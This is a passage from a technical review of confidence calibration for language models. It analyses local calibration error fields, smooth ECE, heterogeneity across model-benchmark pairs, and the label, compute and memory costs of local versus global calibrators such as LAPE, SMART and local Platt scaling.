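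No single value of α suits every confidence. If the true error at confidence 0.5 is +0.2, reaching the right value of 0.7 takes an α of about 2.1. With the same α, a confidence of 0.9 with a true error of −0.2 drops to 0.54 instead of 0.7. The corrected confidence can therefore be wrong even when the estimate of the field is exact. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present the field mainly as a way to diagnose errors, and the correction as one possible use of it.

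### Simulations with a known field

The first simulation had 10,000 points in three clusters. The model's logits were right in one cluster, 1 too high in another and 1 too low in the third. A stated confidence of 0.7 therefore meant a true probability of 0.70, 0.46 or 0.86, depending on the cluster. The pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled. The method did not use the cluster labels, but the field it estimated had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on test points.

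In a second simulation, the error rose and fell in waves across a square. The method worked well except where the waves were both weak and closely spaced. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also trained a larger network to predict each residual directly, without averaging over neighbours. With four or five waves across the square, that network's predictions had almost no correlation with the true error pattern.

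Choosing the settings by validation Brier score usually worked almost as well as choosing them with knowledge of the true field, with a median loss of correlation of 0.008. But with the weakest waves, two of the five choices lowered the correlation by 0.41 and 0.56. The simulated inputs also had only two dimensions, while a language model's hidden state has a thousand or more.

### Smooth ECE

For real models the true field is unknown, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measure calibration in the discovered regions with smooth ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) developed this measure in *Smooth ECE* because ordinary ECE can jump after a tiny change in confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, half are wrong, and all have confidence 0.5. The ECE is 0. If a bin edge lies at 0.5 and the confidences move to 0.499 for the right answers and 0.501 for the wrong ones, the ECE becomes 0.501.

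Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a Gaussian-weighted average of the residuals of answers with nearby confidences. It then averages the absolute values of these smoothed residuals, giving more weight to confidences that occur more often. More residuals cancel when the Gaussian is wider, so the result falls as the width increases. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the one width that equals the resulting error. In the example, smooth ECE rises only from 0 to about 0.02.

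Like ordinary ECE, smooth ECE misses opposite errors at the same confidence.

### Forty-eight pairs of model and benchmark

The main study covers twelve base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Three of the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. A model's confidence is the probability of its chosen option among those offered. The fourth benchmark, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot responses and a person's choice between them.

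An input belongs to the overconfident region if δ̂ is below −0.05 and to the underconfident region if it is above 0.05. The measure of hidden error is the smooth ECE of the worse region minus the smooth ECE of the whole test set. These are the average gaps when Kobalczyk and van der Schaar resampled the test answers, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

| Models | HH-RLHF | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
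|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: 1.7, 4, 8 | 0.083, 0.101, 0.132 | 0.074, 0.062, 0.069 | 0.013, 0.031, 0.066 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 |
| Ministral-3: 3, 8, 14 | 0.060, 0.003, 0.118 | 0.033, 0.081, 0.010 | 0.026, 0.051, 0.046 | 0.048, 0.046, 0.057 |
| Llama-3: 1, 3, 8 | 0.011, 0.106, 0.002 | 0.038, 0.124, 0.064 | 0.005, 0.015, 0.029 | 0.084, 0.064, 0.082 |
| Gemma-3: 1, 4, 12 | 0.067, 0.002, 0.040 | 0.002, 0.020, 0.026 | 0.110, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.002 |

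The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs. With the threshold for a region set anywhere from 0.01 to 0.15, instead of at 0.05, the number stayed between 14 and 20. In some of the other pairs, the model was overconfident by similar amounts almost everywhere.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst region held 41% of the test examples on average across the 18 pairs, but the region sizes in their appendix average about 26% for those pairs and range from 0.7% to 48%. The smallest region, for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, holds about eight questions. With so few answers, even a calibrated model would often show an error above 0.1. Most of the other regions are large enough to matter.

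The gaps also do not prove that a global calibrator would fail. The model computes its confidence from the same hidden state that the embedding uses, so a region could consist of answers with high confidence. If the model were overconfident only on those answers, the region would have a larger error than the whole test set, and a global calibrator could remove that error.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a region worse than the whole in 80% of pairs when they averaged residuals among neighbours in the learned embedding, but in 58% when they used the original hidden states. With the original states, they mostly found general overconfidence. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the learned regions cut across the subject categories, so a developer who listed subjects as groups would have missed them.

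### A judge of chatbot responses

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main example is Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. The model is given a prompt and two responses in random order, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the first response being better. Over the whole test set, it seemed only moderately miscalibrated. Within the two discovered regions, the calibration errors were much larger and had opposite signs, even for inputs with similar confidence. The dataset's own division into helpfulness and harmlessness did not reveal this pattern.

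Opposite signs alone would be weak evidence of heterogeneity here, because a preference task produces them without it. Suppose a judge gives the first response a probability of 0.9 when people prefer it only 70% of the time. Swapping the two responses changes the judge's probability to 0.1 and the true probability to 0.3. The error is −0.2 in one order and +0.2 in the other, but a shared curve that maps 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3 corrects both. The stronger evidence in the Qwen3-8B example is that reliability differed between the regions at similar confidence, which no shared curve can correct.

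### Comparison with global calibrators

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared their local correction with two global methods, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, both fitted on the training answers. Both global methods improved smooth ECE on the whole test set, averaged over the twelve models. They were less consistent within the discovered regions and often made calibration worse where it had been good. The local correction lowered calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions and did not worsen it elsewhere.

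The test favours the local correction, because the same field defines the regions and makes the correction. Inputs fall into the well-calibrated region when δ̂ is close to zero, so the method hardly changes their confidence and can do little harm there. In the overconfident region, it lowers the confidence of every answer. Isotonic regression uses no information about the regions. The result isn't circular, because the regions are drawn without test labels, and it shows that the estimated errors carry over to new answers. But it exaggerates the advantage a user would see on regions drawn in some other way.

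Luo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also measuring LoRe's local errors with a different network's embedding. Another check would be to compare Brier scores over the whole test set, which doesn't require regions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report the comparison only in smooth ECE, though they give Brier scores for the uncorrected confidences. Across the four thresholds, the worst region's Brier score was typically 0.013 to 0.025 higher than the whole test set's. This difference is weak support, because harder questions have higher Brier scores even when the model is calibrated.

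The advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was larger when δ̂ varied more between inputs. Some link of this kind is unavoidable, because a nearly constant field gives every input about the same correction. A developer can still use it by computing the spread of δ̂ before deciding whether to test a local calibrator.

### Shuffled labels, new seeds and resampling

The method searches for regions with large errors, so it could find some by chance. To test for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took six of the pairs, shuffled the labels of the training and validation answers, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each pair. The test labels stayed in place. In a separate check, they trained the embedding again with different random starting points. The results were:

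| Benchmark and model | Spread of δ̂, real labels | Spread of δ̂, shuffled | Gap, real labels | Gap, shuffled | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.173 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.87 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.84 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.95 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.96 |
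| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.137 | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.81 |

The real gap was larger than the shuffled one in all six pairs. But for Qwen3-8B, the shuffled labels gave a gap of 0.063, which would have been large enough to count among the 18.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the variation under shuffled labels to random fluctuations, but shuffling also creates a pattern that the embedding can learn. After shuffling, every input has the same chance of a label of 1, which is about 0.5 on HH-RLHF. The expected residual is then −0.4 for an input with confidence 0.9 and +0.4 for one with confidence 0.1, so the method can learn to sort inputs by confidence. If it did so for Qwen3-8B, the gap of 0.063 with shuffled labels comes from dividing the answers into ranges of confidence. A global curve might then correct nearly half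 of the 0.135 gap found with the real labels, while correcting the rest would require information about the input.

The runs with different starting points produced similar fields. Each pair of runs agreed on the sign of δ̂ for 79% to 91% of test inputs. But all the runs used the same training examples, so a pattern that exists only in that sample would appear in every run.

Resampling the test answers gave 95% intervals for the gaps, and the intervals for all 18 large gaps lay above zero. The regions were held fixed during resampling, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from learning the embedding. Together, the checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the largest gaps, such as Ministral-3-14B's on HH-RLHF. The evidence against chance is weaker for the 12 large gaps that were not given the shuffling test, especially those close to 0.06.

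### Does heterogeneity grow with model size?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar find that heterogeneity increases with size in several model families. They suggest that larger models improve faster in some domains than in others, so their confidence becomes more accurate in some domains but stays wrong elsewhere.

The gaps provide little support for this. They rise steadily with size in only four of the 16 combinations of model family and benchmark, and the largest model has a bigger gap than the smallest in eight. On HH-RLHF, Qwen3's gap grows from 0.083 to 0.132 with size, but Llama's goes from 0.011 to 0.106 and then down to 0.002. The spread of δ̂ may track size more closely than the gap does, but a wide spread can also come from errors that vary with confidence, as in the preference task. Each family has only three sizes, none above 14 billion parameters, so the trend is too uncertain to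 extend to much larger models.

### Models trained to follow instructions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models because earlier work found them better calibrated and because their confidences cover a wider range. Most people, however, use models trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. The study also tested only right-or-wrong outcomes and two-way preferences, leaving open-ended text to future work.

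Recent evidence on calibration after instruction training is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models and found that tuning raised ECE in five pairs and lowered it in three, roughly halving it for the two Qwen2.5 models. Both papers compare average error, which can change while heterogeneity stays the same.

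According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), when instruction-tuned models state their confidence in words, they default to a few high values that don't correlate with accuracy. A global calibrator can then do little more than replace each value with the average accuracy of the answers that received it.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence in eleven chat and reasoning models. On average, the models were overconfident, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. This was also true on logic problems from a law-school entrance test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but they were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Llama-3.1-8B was the only exception to this pattern. These averages do not compare answers given with the same confidence, so one shared curve might still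 correct much of the error.

Another of their tests comes closer to isolating heterogeneity. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%.

Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with question difficulty. This slope is close to 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty, and 0 if confidence adjusts fully. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so the model's confidence averaged about 80% whether the guess was very likely or very unlikely to fall within the margin. A global curve could not correct that, but a calibrator that used the margin could. The reasoning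 models adjusted much better on this task, so a local calibrator has less to correct.

Some models are overconfident on every type of question, or underconfident on every type. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. If a model's confidence is off by a similar amount on each type, one shared correction may be enough.

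The most direct evidence of heterogeneity in a tuned model comes from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, which tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. After applying multicalibration by topic, the researchers looked at 87 computer-security answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. These seemed well calibrated on average, with 76.1% confidence and 74.7% accuracy. For 34 of them, the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and only 50.0% of those 34 were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

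The researchers then formed groups from such features of the reasoning and compared Brier scores on all held-out answers, so the scores do not depend on regions that the method chose for itself:

| Calibrator | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, one for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 |

The fall from 0.184 to 0.139 is much larger than the improvement of at most 0.004 that Detommaso and colleagues got over a global calibrator by using question clusters. Much of the fall probably comes from information in the reasoning that the raw score had not used, so a better raw score might achieve some of it. The groups also took more work to define than regions learned from errors. People read samples of the reasoning and wrote diagnostic questions, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty,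 and another language model then answered them for every response.

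## What local calibration costs in labels, fitting and running time

Local calibrators take work to form groups, and their corrections are also less certain than one fitted to all the labelled examples, because each relies on only the examples in or near one region.

If n labelled answers fall in a region with true accuracy p, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.7, that is 0.065 with 50 labels and 0.023 with 400. A developer who divides 400 labels equally among eight regions therefore gets eight estimates that are typically off by about 0.06, instead of one that is off by about 0.02. This helps only if the regions' accuracies differ by at least 0.06.

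### When separate corrections pay

Suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.7, N labels are split equally among K regions, and the calibrator can only add an offset to the confidence. Let σ² = p(1 − p) be the variance of a single outcome and V the variance of the true offsets across regions.

A shared offset uses all the labels, so sampling error adds only σ²/N to the expected Brier score. But it ignores the differences between regions, which adds V. Separate offsets remove V, but each relies on N/K labels, so sampling error adds Kσ²/N. Separate offsets are better if

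V > (K − 1)σ²/N.

With 2,000 labels, 20 regions and p = 0.7, the right-hand side is 19 × 0.21/2,000, or about 0.0020. Its square root is 0.045, so the true offsets must typically differ from their average by about 0.045 or more. Here is the same threshold for other numbers of labels and regions:

| Labels | 2 regions | 5 regions | 20 regions | 100 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.141 | 0.322 |
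| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.102 |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

In the geography and law example, the offsets are 0.2 in opposite directions, so separate corrections would be better on average with as few as six labels. Real differences are often much smaller. The largest improvement that Detommaso and colleagues got from question clusters was about 0.004. Offsets of about 0.06 would produce that improvement with unlimited labels, since the improvement is the square of the offset. With 2,000 labels and 20 regions, sampling error would cancel half of the improvement.

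Local Platt scaling fits both a slope and an intercept in each region, which roughly doubles the loss from sampling error and raises the threshold for 20 regions from 0.045 to 0.063. Lin and colleagues had 1,917 calibration examples for bug repair. With that many examples and a model that is right 40% of the time, the threshold is about 0.02 for three clusters and 0.055 for 13. This may be one reason why local curves brought only small gains on that task.

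Developers can't observe V directly, because sampling error also makes regions look different. If 20 regions have exactly the same accuracy and 100 labels each, their measured accuracies will still have a standard deviation of about 0.046. Developers should subtract the sampling variance, 0.0021 here, from the measured variance before deciding whether to split.

### Shrinking towards the global correction

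A calibrator can also use a compromise between the shared offset and the region's own offset:

offset = shared + w × (region − shared), with w = V / (V + σ²/n).

Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. Suppose that V is 0.002, the shared offset is zero, and one region's confidence appears to be 0.10 too high. The correction then depends on how many labels the region has:

| Labels in the region | w | Offset |
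|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.009 |
| 100 | 0.49 | −0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | −0.090 |

With 20 regions of 100 labels each, a shared offset and separate offsets have almost the same error when V = 0.002. Shrinkage has about half the error of either, but it requires estimating V from the data, and two or three regions are too few to do that well.

LAPE mixes a global calibrator with the labels of nearby examples, using a weight α chosen for a similar reason. With 2,000 stored examples, it uses at most 22 neighbours for each input, and an accuracy of 0.7 measured on 22 examples has a standard error of about 0.10. This helps explain why LAPE needs a global calibrator when labels are scarce. In Wang and colleagues' test of six calibration-set sizes, adding LAPE to vector scaling lowered NLL by 16% to 24% at every size.

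Developers can also choose which answers to label. If a region makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample of 2,000 includes only about 20 from it. An input's region is known before anyone checks the answer, so developers can label more answers from rare regions. They then have to give those answers less weight when fitting the global part, or it will no longer reflect the real mix of inputs.

Whether more labels are worth collecting depends on how many answers the calibrator will be used for. In the earlier decision example, checking an answer by hand had a loss of 0.4, and separate values for geography and law reduced the average loss per answer by 0.05. Labelling an answer also means checking it by hand, so each label has the same loss of 0.4. If a local calibrator needs 1,600 more labels than a global one, they add a total loss of 640, which is offset after 12,800 answers. If the regions differ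 less and the reduction is only 0.01 per answer, offsetting that loss takes 64,000 answers.

### Flexible temperature functions

Sampling error also affects a function that predicts a temperature for each input, even though it has no explicit regions. Wang and colleagues cite *Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Robust Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), in which Balanya, Maroñas and Ramos observed that very flexible calibrators can do well with plenty of calibration data but may become fragile when data are scarce.

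The network from Tomani and colleagues feeds ten logits through two layers of five units to a single output, which takes 55 + 30 + 6 = 91 parameters. SMART feeds one number, the margin, through 16 units and has 49. Both are global calibrators, but they show what extra flexibility costs. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the counts compare as follows:

| Calibrator | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One temperature | 1 |
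| SMART | 49 |
| Tomani and colleagues' network | 91 |
| One temperature per class | 1,000 |
| Vector scaling | 2,000 |
| Spline (a smooth curve) | 13,000 |
| Matrix scaling | 1,001,000 |

A calibrator's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how much its results vary between runs. Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted most of these methods five times on 10,000 ImageNet images. For ViT-B/32, the average ECE and its standard deviation between runs were 0.0393 ± 0.0002 for one temperature, 0.0127 ± 0.0097 for the 91-parameter network, 0.0081 ± 0.0012 for the spline and 0.0071 ± 0.0018 for SMART. The spline has over 100 times as many parameters as the 91-parameter network, but its ECE varied about one-eighth as much.

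Tomani and colleagues fitted their network on 5,000 images for the CIFAR datasets and 12,500 for ImageNet, and they report that it needs about as much data as simpler calibrators. Guo, Tao and colleagues disagree: when they varied the number of calibration images for ViT-B/32, Tomani's network was unstable with medium-sized calibration sets. A single temperature stopped improving once the set reached a moderate size, while SMART kept improving and ended with the lowest ECE.

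They also describe SMART as effective with only 50 labelled images, although they found that every method performed poorly with very little data. With 50 labels, one can estimate this classifier's overall accuracy only to within about 0.06. SMART may still improve on raw confidence with so few labels, but a calibration error below 0.01 would be mostly due to luck.

Differences in the number of parameters don't fully explain the differences in fitting time. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the total running time was 2.4 seconds for one temperature, 23 for SMART, 29 for the spline, 1,050 for the 91-parameter network and 5,458 for one temperature per class. The network's training schedule is a more likely cause of its long running time than the work it does for each image, which is the explanation Guo, Tao and colleagues give. Tomani and colleagues apparently use 100,000 training steps of 1,000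 images each, and a network with 91 parameters needs very little arithmetic per image. The slowest method searched a fine grid of temperatures for every class, and a better search would probably take far less time.

Even an hour and a half is acceptable for a calibrator that a developer fits once, but checking the result can be harder. SMART's loss has two smoothing settings, and Guo, Tao and colleagues tried 12 combinations with fairly narrow smoothing on each of two ImageNet classifiers. ECE was 0.0132 or lower in 22 of the 24 cases. In the other two it was 0.0226 and 0.0311, and the larger figure is worse than the 0.0217 obtained with a single temperature on the same classifier. A developer would need separate labelled data to notice such a failure.

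### Work for each answer

A global curve adds almost nothing to the time a model takes to answer. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes temperature scaling as having minimal computational complexity. Separate curves for known groups add little more time, because the calibrator only has to look up which curve to use.

LAPE does more work, because it searches for neighbours and chooses its settings again for every input. Wang and colleagues give the work per query as roughly proportional to

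d log N + A × M²,

where N is the number of stored examples, d is the number of coordinates in the embedding, A is the number of weights α to try and M is the largest neighbourhood to try. The search for neighbours takes d log N, because a tree built in advance lets LAPE skip most of the stored examples. Such trees save little when an embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so Wang and colleagues suggest compressing it first.

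Choosing the settings takes work proportional to A × M². LAPE hides each neighbour's label in turn, so trying every neighbourhood size up to M takes about M²/2 predictions for each weight. By default, M is half the square root of N, so M² is N/4 and this work grows in proportion to the number of stored examples. Trying every size in the default range takes 28 predictions per weight with 250 examples and 247 with 2,000.

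Wang and colleagues timed LAPE on a laptop-class processor, first with a simple loop and then in batches of 256 queries. These are the times per query:

| Stored examples | Simple loop | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.44 ms | 0.15 ms |
| 500 | 2.42 ms | 0.29 ms |
| 1,000 | 2.12 ms | 0.33 ms |
| 2,000 | 3.03 ms | 0.63 ms |

A service that receives one query at a time would probably run closer to the slower figures. If the time per query keeps growing in proportion to the number of examples, it would reach about 16 ms with 50,000 examples, even in batches, though a developer could set a lower limit on the neighbourhood size.

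Meta's models make a million predictions per second. At that rate, LAPE's 0.63 ms per prediction would keep about 630 such processors busy. In a chatbot that takes a second to answer, though, nobody would notice the delay.

The benefit also varies between inputs. In a synthetic test, Wang and colleagues ranked inputs by how much the true probabilities varied among their neighbours. LAPE lowered the average error of the probabilities from 0.112 to 0.094 for the 30% of inputs with the most variation, but only from 0.0151 to 0.0145 for the 30% with the least. A system could save time by searching for neighbours only when the global calibrator gives a doubtful probability, where there is more to gain.

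### When the embedding costs more than the calibrator

LAPE usually reuses an embedding that the classifier has already computed. Local Platt scaling instead runs a separate model on every revision. That model has 8 billion parameters, more than the smallest language models that Lin and colleagues calibrated.

The computation a language model does for each token it processes or generates is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so adding the embedding model more than doubles the computation for a 7-billion-parameter model but adds only about 11% for a 72-billion-parameter one. The delay grows less than the computation because an embedding model processes all tokens at once, while a language model generates them one by one. Using the language model's own hidden states, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do, would avoid nearly all of this extra computation and delay, but nobody has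 shown that they would cluster code revisions equally well.

Lin and colleagues left out two other sources of confidence, p(True) and the agreement among several sampled answers, because both need extra runs of the language model. They consider the delay incomparable with that of methods that run the model once. That is a fair objection to repeated sampling, but local Platt scaling also adds a pass through a large model. Computing p(True) takes a similar pass to produce a single "True" or "False" token, so the two may add about the same delay for a small language model.

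*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for engineers, roughly estimates that language models typically take 0.5 to 5 seconds per decision, compared with 10 to 70 ms for specialised models, though the times depend on hardware and model size. Five extra samples would add 2.5 to 25 seconds if the model produced them one after another. Producing them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A LAPE search with 2,000 examples takes about a thousandth of the time of even a fast answer.

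Sampling produces new information about the answer, which could justify the extra running time. But agreement between samples is a raw score that may need calibrating, so sampling does not remove the need for labels.

### Memory, refitting and auditing

A temperature takes up four bytes, and SMART takes up about 200. Methods that look up neighbours have to keep their examples. Storing 10,000 embeddings of 2,048 numbers takes about 82 MB, or 2 MB after compression to 50 numbers each. Either version fits easily on a phone, but an 8-billion-parameter embedding model needs about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter.

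Refitting is a bigger burden because it requires new labels when the mix of inputs or the model's accuracy changes. With 400 new labels, the estimate of overall accuracy has a standard error of 0.023. Splitting them evenly across 20 regions leaves 20 in each and raises the standard error for each region to 0.10. Estimating accuracy in every region as precisely as overall accuracy would take 8,000 labels.

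Neighbour methods can add new examples without retraining, but old examples remain misleading until someone removes them. LoRe averages how often the model was right on similar examples, so replacing the underlying model means collecting the new model's answers to every stored example. If people judged the old answers by hand, they have to judge the new ones too. LAPE stores the true class of each example, so its labels remain valid when the model is replaced, and only the embeddings and global probabilities need recomputing.

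Checking many corrections also takes more data than checking one. If a region's accuracy is 0.7, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 320 labels that the calibrator has not used, or about 6,500 for 20 regions. Even if all 20 regions are perfectly calibrated, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a stricter test for each region, and detecting the same gap then takes more than twice as many labels.

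Some calibrators are easier to inspect than others. A developer can plot each cluster's Platt curve and look for a negative slope, or plot SMART's temperature against the margin. No single plot can show how a network with ten inputs behaves. With a neighbour method, a reviewer can look at the examples behind a surprising correction and may find wrong labels or a poor embedding.

The table below compares the main requirements and gains. The first three rows come from the same test, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The other rows come from different tasks, so they should not be ranked against the first three. A dash means the source gives no figure.

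| Method | Labels | Fitting | Extra work per answer | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 10,000 | 2.4 s in total | One division per logit | ECE from 0.0365 to 0.0217 |
| SMART | 10,000 | 23 s in total | Network with 49 parameters | ECE from 0.0365 to 0.0052 |
| Tomani and colleagues' network | 10,000 | 1,050 s in total | Network with 91 parameters | ECE from 0.0365 to 0.0095 |
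| Local Platt scaling | 1,615 to 1,917, plus labels for choosing among 60 settings | – | Pass through an 8-billion-parameter model and a neighbour search | Over a global curve: ECE lower by at most 0.05 on bug repair; from 0.25 to 0.10 for CodeLlama-7B on code review |
| LAPE | Can reuse the global calibrator's labels | – | 0.15 to 0.63 ms with 250 to 2,000 examples | Over a global calibrator: NLL 24% lower in a synthetic test, 0.2% lower on CIFAR-10 |
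| Repeated sampling | None for the samples themselves | None | About 0.5 to 5 s per sample | – |
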